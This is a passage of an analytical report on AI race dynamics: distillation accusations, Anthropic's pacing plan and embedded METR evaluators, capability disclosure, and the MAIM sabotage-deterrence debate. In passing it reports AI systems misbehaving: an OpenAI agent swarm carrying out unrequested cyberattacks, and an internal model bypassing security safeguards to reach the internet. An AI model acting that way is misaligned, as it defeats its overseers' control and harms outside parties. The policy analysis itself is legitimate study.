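Their most disputed claim is that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had said the same in July, adding that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. Moonshot had not responded when NDTV published *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected that Kratsios had offered no evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

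Some outside evidence suggests that K3 learned from Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. But K3 could have learned to do this from older Claude models or from Claude's answers on public websites, so the finding does not show that it learned from Fable.

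The timing weakens the strongest version of the accusation. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV says that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, before it could plausibly have distilled Fable. Fable was still new on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department restricted it and Anthropic switched off access worldwide. K3 came out on 16 July. A model as large as K3 cannot have acquired its basic abilities from Fable in so short a time, though Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine K3 in the last weeks before its release.

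### The replies, and American distillation

None of the six companies immediately responded to the September advisory, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the advisory a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry. The next day, China's commerce ministry said that the claims were groundless, that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that Washington was applying a double standard. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the statement in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

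American developers do distil models. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, points out that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and that academics routinely distil commercial models for research. But Google owns the models it copies, and most of the academics are not building competing products.

xAI is a closer parallel. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company had used OpenAI's output to train its own models, according to OpenAI's account in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Anthropic is defending itself against music publishers who say it copied song lyrics without a licence to train Claude, and maintains that this was fair use.

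The double standard matters for deciding whom to punish, but it does not weaken the argument that disclosure accelerates rivals. A company that distils a model gains the same abilities whether it is in Beijing or California. If anything, the xAI case broadens the argument by showing that a leader's release can also help domestic competitors, which have easier access to the model and face no export controls on chips.

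### Whether announcements have led to theft

The clearest evidence that copiers react to a disclosure comes from MiniMax. Anthropic says it was monitoring MiniMax's copying campaign when it released a new Claude model, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The release changed what MiniMax copied, but it cannot have caused the decision to copy, which MiniMax had already made. The release also made the new model available to copy, as well as revealing that it existed.

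Alibaba's campaign is a better test of the effect of an announcement alone. Anthropic says the campaign began on 22 April, the same month it announced the restricted Mythos Preview, and its letter linked distillation to China's efforts to reach Mythos's capabilities. Alibaba would probably have run some campaign that spring in any case, since NSA, CISA and FBI say it had already distilled Claude in late 2025. News of Mythos may well have given it a reason to hurry, but without access to Mythos it could learn only from Anthropic's weaker public models.

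In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the computer systems Google uses to train AI. Prosecutors said he began copying files in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. He took details that Google had never published, and because he worked there, he did not need an announcement to know they were valuable.

Weights have also leaked soon after an announcement. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA models and offered the weights to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta made the leak possible by giving copies to many outsiders. If it had published only the models' test scores, researchers would have had no weights to pass on.

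None of these is a case where an announcement alone led to a theft that would not otherwise have happened. That is weaker evidence against such thefts than it seems, because an intelligence service that stole a model's weights would try to keep the theft secret, and the victim might never notice. Even if a theft became public, there would rarely be a record of when the thief chose the target.

A leading project is also a target for theft whether or not it discloses its capabilities. Its products, prices and hiring show roughly how good it is, and Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project well before the United States acknowledged it. Thieves learn the most from an announcement when the capability is used only inside the company. Even then, testers, investors and departing employees may spread the news.

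Disclosure could still change how hard a state tries to steal a model. A 2024 report on securing model weights by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security by the attacker each should withstand. The fourth is meant to stop a leading state's standard operations, and the fifth its few top-priority operations. RAND judged that developers could not yet reach the fifth level. If a report such as METR's persuaded a government to make Anthropic a top-priority target instead of an ordinary one, security that had been adequate would no longer be enough, even though METR had revealed nothing that helped anyone break in.

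A developer can limit the risk of copying by proving its model's capabilities through a private inspection instead of a release. Rivals can use a released model's answers as training data, but a private inspection gives them no answers to copy. The inspector's published result can still give rivals a reason to steal the weights, so the developer needs to secure the weights first.

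## Attempts to reassure rival AI developers through disclosure

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to permanent inspection by outsiders working within the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing, or developing AI more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can keep up. He argued for this because AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

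Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic took the first step without waiting for the others. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei called this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down, because evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company did what it claimed.

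Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Musk's version could make rivals more nervous. If companies kept researching but released less, each would lose its best evidence of the others' progress, and mutual restraint is harder to sustain when companies take longer to detect each other's advances.

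### Who sees what inside Anthropic

By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

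| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic can redact only information in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). METR's judgment could be useful to a competitor, who cannot read the redacted passage.

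Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations. It compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, although Anthropic chose METR and a bank cannot choose its examiner. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but thinks they will not get quite the employee-like access that was promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

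Unlike a single company's evaluators, METR covered four rival companies in its pilot assessment earlier in 2026. Charnock and colleagues call it the first cross-company assessment of the risks of internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its models inside the company. An inspector with access to several rivals could tell them all whether any of them was racing without revealing any company's methods. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes a scheme in which a single auditor tests several developers' models and all the developers pause if any model fails.

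Protecting secrets makes such comparisons harder. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This separation reduces the risk that Anthropic's methods will reach OpenAI through METR, but it leaves the people who know most about Anthropic poorly placed to compare it with OpenAI.

### Whether any rival slowed down

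OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September, but only after an internal model had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI would probably have needed to respond to that breach whatever Anthropic disclosed. By the end of November it was unclear whether the pause was still in force, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

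Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post critical of Amodei's proposals. The releases suggest that Amodei's call had not stopped Google from releasing new models. But Google had probably begun work on them before his September essay, so they don't show that it ignored him or sped up in response.

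Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It did not say that a rival's openness had persuaded it to do so. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued and would recover part of the lost time. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them.

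Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival three months behind could close nearly half the gap by continuing at full speed. Anthropic did not make the delay conditional on anyone else slowing down, so a competitor could benefit from it without giving anything up.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model to research how to improve future models' capabilities for the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, and a critical level of capability. The waits would then add 84 days. Amodei wants the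 law to require 60 to 90 days per model, which would add 360 to 540 days.

Restraint is more convincing when it is costly, and investors did not seem to think the restraint Anthropic announced would cost it much. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, or may have thought a safer company would face less trouble later.

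OpenAI has said that its pause hurt its competitive position. Its 30 November statement called for common industry standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). It evidently does not expect openness alone to protect a careful company. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman took his employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, but doubted that all the leading developers would easily agree.

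Antitrust law may also discourage private disclosure. Competitors who privately share their development schedules and agree to slow down could look like a cartel, and Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate. Without one, a company that wants to reassure a rival may have to do so publicly or through an evaluator.

OpenAI copied Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, so disclosure seems to have affected a rival's promises of openness more than its speed. Amodei thinks good practices usually spread through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in them. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Either way, a company could copy a practice to attract staff and remain just as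 worried about its competitors.

Amodei writes that being the leading company makes it easier to influence others' safety practices, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Two ways to read Anthropic's index

Anthropic's September index, which measures the share of its AI research that Claude leads, relies on Claude's own ratings. The measurement is therefore fairly easy to repeat, but an outsider cannot tell whether the ratings are too generous or whether a newer version of Claude would rate the same tasks differently.

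The index can reasonably be read as candour. Amodei had just argued that AI's growing role in AI research was a reason to slow down, and Anthropic then published a number that let people judge how quickly that role was growing. It could have withheld the rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months.

A competitor's research director could see the same figure as a reason to hurry. If the competitor's own models led 10 per cent of comparable work, the index would suggest that the company was behind and could automate much more. If they led 40 per cent, the director might feel less pressure, but Anthropic cannot choose which of these readers sees the figure.

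The index also doesn't measure speed. If it counts shares of working time, and Claude did its 26 per cent instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). METR's later estimate of about 2 times suggests that AI also helped considerably with work that people still led, or that the index measures something other than time.

Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic also reported a more alarming figure, a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. This does not make research four times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. A rival who saw only the productivity figure could badly overestimate Anthropic's pace, so a company trying to reassure its competitors would do well to publish an estimate of overall research speed with it.

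### Reporting computing power without starting a race

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what share of the computing power they use to run models internally goes to models that do research and other sensitive work. Overseers would want this figure because a rising share could show that a company was automating its research. Competitors would want it for the same reason, which is why Charnock and colleagues fear a race.

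One proposed remedy is to publish a normalised figure, but this protects trade secrets better than it prevents a race. For example, a developer that increased the number of chips running its research models from 10,000 to 40,000 in three months could publish an index that rises from 100 to 400. The index would hide the number of chips, but competitors would still see the fourfold increase, which might make them race.

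A vaguer public summary would alarm competitors less but also inform the public less. For figures that might intensify a race, Charnock and colleagues recommend confidential reports to a regulator, or to an evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement. This could show overseers the increase without revealing it to rivals, which seems the better solution as long as the recipient keeps the information secret and has the power to act on it.

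The timing of a report can also reveal information. The proposal calls for a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's use of its internal models changes significantly. Competitors would know from an early public report that something important had happened, even before reading it. Developers could avoid this by publishing on a fixed schedule and sending urgent reports only to regulators.

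Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four disclosures:

- what worrying behaviour the developer monitors its models for, and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safety measures it uses
- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews

This shorter list leaves out computing power. A rival would learn little from most of the items about how to build a better model, though a sharp fall in human review could reveal that research was becoming more automated.

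Outsiders would struggle to verify a developer's disclosures without access to the company. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report can count against them if it later proves false. That may be true when the report goes to a regulator who can punish them, but it reassures a foreign government much less. Charnock and colleagues also warn that compulsory disclosure could discourage companies from examining themselves closely, since they might have to publish what they found.

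### Whether a developer can show its level without its method

METR's November assessment, which reported Anthropic's speed-up but not the methods behind it, is the best evidence that capabilities can be disclosed separately from methods. However, the two are not fully separable. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks. An evaluator can measure what a model does today without knowing how the company trained it, but it is harder to predict how good the next model will be, which is what a rival worried about being overtaken next year would most want to know.

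OpenAI has proposed safety thresholds that draw on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which developers could report while revealing little about their methods. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens, so a lower number means better prediction. But according to Webtekno, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

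Developers divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' perplexities hard to compare. Suppose two models each give the same passage a probability of about one in a million. If the first divides it into 10 tokens and the second into 20, their perplexities are 4 and 2 (4¹⁰ and 2²⁰ are both about a million). The second model looks much better, although both predicted the passage equally well.

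An evaluator could correct for this by giving every model the same private text and comparing the total probability each assigns to it. OpenAI's published data came from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat its measurement. A more serious problem is that the measurement misses gains from reasoning, so a model could become far more capable at research without getting much better at predicting text.

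An inspector could run the same private tasks inside each company, which would come closer to showing how advanced each developer is without revealing its methods. This would work best for current abilities. The companies would still have to decide whether to publish the results, since the race models suggest that proving two rivals are nearly tied can make both less careful.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

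Governments have agreed to exchange much less than Anthropic shows METR. At a White House meeting in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. A new dialogue would also let them share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in control, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), which reports the US treasury secretary's remarks of 10 November.

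Two countries could explain to each other how they test models, and alert each other to incidents, without sharing test results or revealing how capable their best models are. Explaining the test methods would also help if they later wanted to compare results. An incident alert could serve the same purpose as a military hotline.

An honest alert could also reveal a new capability. If an American laboratory reported that a model had broken out of a secure system using an unfamiliar method, Chinese officials would learn that an American model could do so. The most serious incidents would often reveal the most, so a government might delay the alerts its rival most needed.

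The two presidents met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence", his preferred term for AI, and said "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Chinese officials could not measure the American lead from his claim, and his rejection of global rules gave them little reason to expect the United States to slow down.

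Xi urged the APEC members to cooperate on trade and technology, while American limits on China's access to advanced chips still caused friction (HeadTopics, *APEC Summit 2026*, 2026). Neither leader's public remarks showed that the dialogue had made his government less worried about the other. The dialogue was less than two months old, so it is too early to call it a failure.

### Why some Chinese commentators saw containment

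In late September the Global Times interviewed Chinese experts about the American debate on slowing AI. The Russian state outlet Sputnik republished the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that American companies wanted others to slow down while they kept going. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

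These commentators don't speak for China's leaders, and a state newspaper has its own reasons for choosing them. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said more generally that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper efforts to govern AI. None of this shows what Chinese officials privately thought of Amodei's proposal.

But the suspicion had some basis in what Amodei wrote. He called for tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, and argued that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they could slow down without losing it. A Chinese reader could believe he was sincere about safety and still conclude that his plan was meant to keep China behind. Verifying that American companies followed the plan would not remove that objection.

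Embedded evaluators are therefore better suited to reassuring OpenAI than to reassuring the Chinese government. OpenAI might want to know whether Anthropic is keeping its promise to wait 14 days. The Chinese government would also want to know what the United States intends to do with its lead, which METR's evaluators cannot verify by working inside Anthropic.

### How large a lead would reassure Americans

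Evidence about rivals has not reliably calmed American fears. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans kept saying that China was catching up or might win.

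Qian thinks the anxiety persists because people keep finding other Chinese advantages to worry about. Some point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that China lacks the advanced chips to turn that electricity into useful computing power. Others worry about researchers returning to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

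She thinks many Americans are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek and suspect that test scores miss some hidden advantage, so more scores do not reassure them. The reaction she describes resembles the end of the missile gap, when U.S. officials learned that their country was ahead and kept building missiles. But her argument is about psychology, and conversations in Washington cannot show how common this anxiety is or how much it affects policy.

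Some of the worry is also reasonable. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If they released two frontier models a year, waited 90 days after each, and lost a full day of progress for every day of waiting, while Chinese developers did not slow down, the lead would last only about one to two years. With Anthropic's current wait of 14 days, it would last more than six years. Waiting would probably set American developers back less than this, because other research would continue and Chinese developers would have less to copy.

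Qian's question therefore has a rough answer once somebody says how long the slowdown should be. But that answer will persuade only people who believe the estimate of the lead. China could make the estimate more credible by letting an inspector test its best unreleased models. If the tests showed that China was far behind, Washington might feel safe enough to slow down, or it might decide that the chip controls were working and tighten them. Beijing would have to accept that risk before allowing the tests.

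## Whether states could observe each other's AI projects well enough to deter them

A government that cannot inspect a rival's best models could threaten to sabotage them instead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that powerful states would make such threats anyway. It calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

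The name MAIM comes from mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. Under MAIM, a state acts because of what its rival is about to build rather than in retaliation, so it has to know how far the rival has got.

### From espionage to strikes on data centres

A state with the only superintelligence might invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps even disable its rivals' nuclear forces. It could promise not to, but its rivals might not trust the promise, and this commitment problem can lead to preventive war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect that a country such as Russia would not be reassured by American promises.

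Rivals would begin by spying. They could then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours stopping the development of superhuman AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down before the next.

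In their account of MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will sabotage AI projects they find threatening. They recommend that governments make threats of sabotage more orderly by telling each other what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and helping each other distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

There is little evidence yet for the prediction that states will threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. In April 2025, MIRI asked why no such actions were already visible, apart from export controls. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But governments sometimes foresee a dangerous weapon and decide to tolerate it. Nobody attacked North Korea to stop it from building nuclear weapons, and the United States did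 not bomb China's test site in 1964.

### What a foreign government can see

| Sign | What an outsider can learn | What the developer can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Location, size and rough electricity use | Whether the computers are training a model or serving customers |
| Chips | Rough numbers, from factory output and sales records | Smuggled chips, and how efficiently it uses the rest |
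| Staff | Hiring, publications and sudden silences | What people are working on |
| Released models | What those models can do | Better models in reserve |
| Internal capability | Whatever the developer or an insider reveals | Most of the rest |
| Methods | Published research | Unpublished improvements |
| Intentions | Statements and past conduct | Its actual plans |

Data centres are the easiest part of an AI project to find. The largest cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. A government can photograph them by satellite without anyone's permission, and can estimate how many chips they can run from their power supply. If each chip and its cooling needed 2 kilowatts, a site drawing 1,000 megawatts could run about 500,000 chips.

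The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power, its location and its division between training and use among the things that governments could verify now or soon. The division is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on what happens inside the machines, so a government would probably need the host's cooperation.

A state could try spreading the work over many ordinary computers instead of building a large site. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that China might just be able to enlist 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers, but not secretly. That could change if consumer hardware became much more plentiful.

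Internal capability matters most for MAIM, and outsiders know about it largely because developers disclose it. Without METR's report, a foreign intelligence service would probably have needed a source inside Anthropic to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues for relying more on human sources. It predicts that AI will make it easy to collect information by technical means but will also flood the world with disinformation and noise.

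Silence is less informative now than it was for Flerov in 1942, because leading American developers already publish little about their methods. A developer that made a breakthrough could stay quiet without attracting attention.

### Progress that leaves no trace

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips and data centres. A developer could get ahead with a better algorithm, a new model architecture or more efficient learning from data, none of which would be visible to satellites.

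His main example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. It is a good example of an unexpected advance by a company with relatively few chips, but some of the surprise came from overlooking DeepSeek's published research. R1 also did not overtake the leading American model, and MAIM mainly concerns a rival that gets far ahead.

Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make. It might mistake China's stockpiling of advanced chips for a bid for superintelligence and prepare to sabotage it, when China was only setting up a national cloud-computing service. Or its spies might miss a powerful new architecture until it was too late to respond.

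Fast progress makes both mistakes more likely, because governments have less time to check. A government that suspects a rival has made a breakthrough can wait for better evidence or attack without it. It may also worry that the rival suspects it of the same thing and will attack first.

States would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States, some with several sites. He thinks China has the easier task, because American companies have poor security and Chinese ones work closely with a state that can monitor its own people. Chinese companies often release open models, which gives the United States some help. If one side can see much less than the other, it has more reason to plan for the worst.

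The threat of sabotage also gives the leader a reason to understate its progress, and Arnold expects states to use disinformation to do so. MAIM therefore depends on good information about internal capability but gives developers a motive to corrupt one of the few sources of that information.

### A red line nobody can locate

Hendrycks has suggested treating fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs as a red line that would justify sabotage. He calls this an "intelligence recursion" and thinks it would probably last months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

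MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The rivals must also be able and willing to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the state would gain, and the state must weigh the two when it decides. MIRI considers the red line MAIM's biggest weakness.

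A developer could approach fully automated research so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. A foreign government relying on a measure like Anthropic's index would have to decide whether to act at 50 per cent, at 90 per cent, or only when the last supervisor left. If it waited that long, it might have very little time to act.

A model that gets better at ordinary programming also tends to get better at AI research, so governments would struggle to forbid the dangerous ability while allowing the useful one. Developers can also add abilities after a model's initial training, by giving it new tools or training it further. An inspector's accurate test results from March could therefore be out of date by June.

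MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train a frontier model. Governments can monitor both more easily, but would lose some benefits of advanced AI by forbidding them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement to delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely, and ways to locate existing AI chips.

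Even a government that saw the line crossed might not be able to stop the project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one after an attack. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both continued to make progress, but more slowly.

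Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related problem raised by researchers at the RAND Corporation. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. If sabotage had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, continuing would still offer a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence, while stopping would offer none. The threat deters a state only if continuing has some other downside, such as the money it spends or the risk of a wider war.

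### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a decisive capability, and that monitoring catches 80 per cent of true cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 such situations if monitoring also raises false alarms in either 20 or 2 per cent of harmless cases.

| | 20% false-alarm rate | 2% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
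| Dangerous projects caught, out of 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless projects that cause an alarm, out of 950 | 190 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 83% | 32% |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 17% | 68% |
| Chance of danger without an alarm | 1.3% | 1.1% |

With the worse monitoring, the system detects most real threats, but more than four in five of its alarms are false. Harmless projects are so common that the small share wrongly flagged still outnumbers the dangerous ones.

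Better monitoring can lead to fewer attacks or more, depending on how likely danger must be before a government attacks. A government that attacks at a 10 per cent chance or higher would attack 230 times with the worse system and 59 times with the better one. A more cautious government that requires a 50 per cent chance would never attack with the worse system, because even after an alarm the chance of danger would be below that. With the better system it would attack 59 times, and 19 of its targets would be harmless.

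The cautious government's threat is now believable, which might persuade some rivals not to start a dangerous project. But if deterrence worked, a larger share of the remaining alarms would be false. If it reduced the chance of danger from 5 to 1 per cent, about 71 per cent of alarms would be false even with the better system. A government that assumed its alarms were as accurate as before could make a terrible mistake.

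### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

Hendrycks and Khoja agree with Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they attribute those dangers to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM, which is meant to manage them. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a prediction, since a government that had never heard of it could still misread a stockpile of chips. It is less convincing as a defence of MAIM as a recommendation, because a government with sabotage plans ready and a public commitment to use them may find it easier to act on a false alarm.

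They say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. Nobody has seen a recursion, so this is uncertain. Even if the estimate is right, rivals may be slow to detect one. METR took about eleven weeks to assess Anthropic from the inside, and a foreign agency without that access could easily need most of a three- or four-month recursion to be sure it had begun.

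They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, so a rival can fear a response even if it is uncertain. With AI, the defender may not know whether a rival has crossed the line.

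MAIM's proponents reply to the RAND researchers that it can help even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research, and would reveal its hostility by refusing to negotiate. Protection does take money from research, but it is a poor sign of hostility, because companies such as Anthropic also tighten their security to stop thieves. If rivals treated good security as preparation for a bid to dominate them, careful companies would cause false alarms.

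Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger case that sabotage is feasible. Besides the exposed data centres, they point to lax security at most laboratories and to chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Cutting off new chips would avoid MIRI's objection about saved copies, because a saved model does not provide the hardware to train a bigger one. The cutoff would also affect many harmless users of the same chips.

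Finally, they expect the threat of sabotage to lead to inspections. MIRI calls the original version of this argument circular, because the threat is supposed to secure inspections, but a government needs inspections to know when to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja avoid some of the circularity by starting with espionage, which needs no permission, and adding verification later. The Cold War followed roughly this order, but thirty years passed between the first U-2 flights over the Soviet Union and the Stockholm agreement on inspections.

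They give good reasons to expect governments to spy on AI projects and prepare to disrupt them, but much weaker reasons to think that governments will know when to act. Their best remedy is verification, which raises its own problem.

### Access helps inspectors and saboteurs

Inspections could cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Suppose the government sends inspectors after every alarm, and they clear nine out of ten harmless projects without clearing any dangerous ones. The 190 false alarms then fall to 19. Voluntary disclosure can also prevent some false alarms, with less effort. A developer that explains in advance why it is buying 100,000 chips, and lets someone check, may never cause an alarm.

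Refusing inspection would be suspicious but not conclusive. If the developers of all 40 detected dangerous projects refused, and the developers of half the 190 harmless projects also refused because they feared spying, about 70 per cent of the refusals would come from harmless projects. Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors similarly misled Washington.

Those fears would be reasonable. An inspector checking whether a data centre is training a forbidden model might need to know which machines do the training, how they connect and where the records are. A saboteur would want the same information. If the inspector also learned where the developer kept its saved copies, an attack that would have delayed the developer by a week might delay it by months.

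Under MAIM, this extra vulnerability is partly an advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain "visible and vulnerable to each other", because an invulnerable project cannot be deterred. But greater vulnerability makes any attack more damaging, including a mistaken one. It also has to be mutual, because a state that opened its data centres while its rival's stayed shut would only become easier to attack.

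Engineers have proposed ways to limit what inspectors learn. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which devices called network taps record the data moving through a data centre. The operator commits to those records so that it cannot change them later without detection. Inspectors choose a random sample, and computers with no outside connection check whether the declared program produced it. Ideally, the inspectors learn little beyond whether the records match the declaration.

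Inspectors can check a large data centre by examining a small random sample of its records. If 1 per cent of the records were false, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only if the taps capture everything, which someone still has to check physically.

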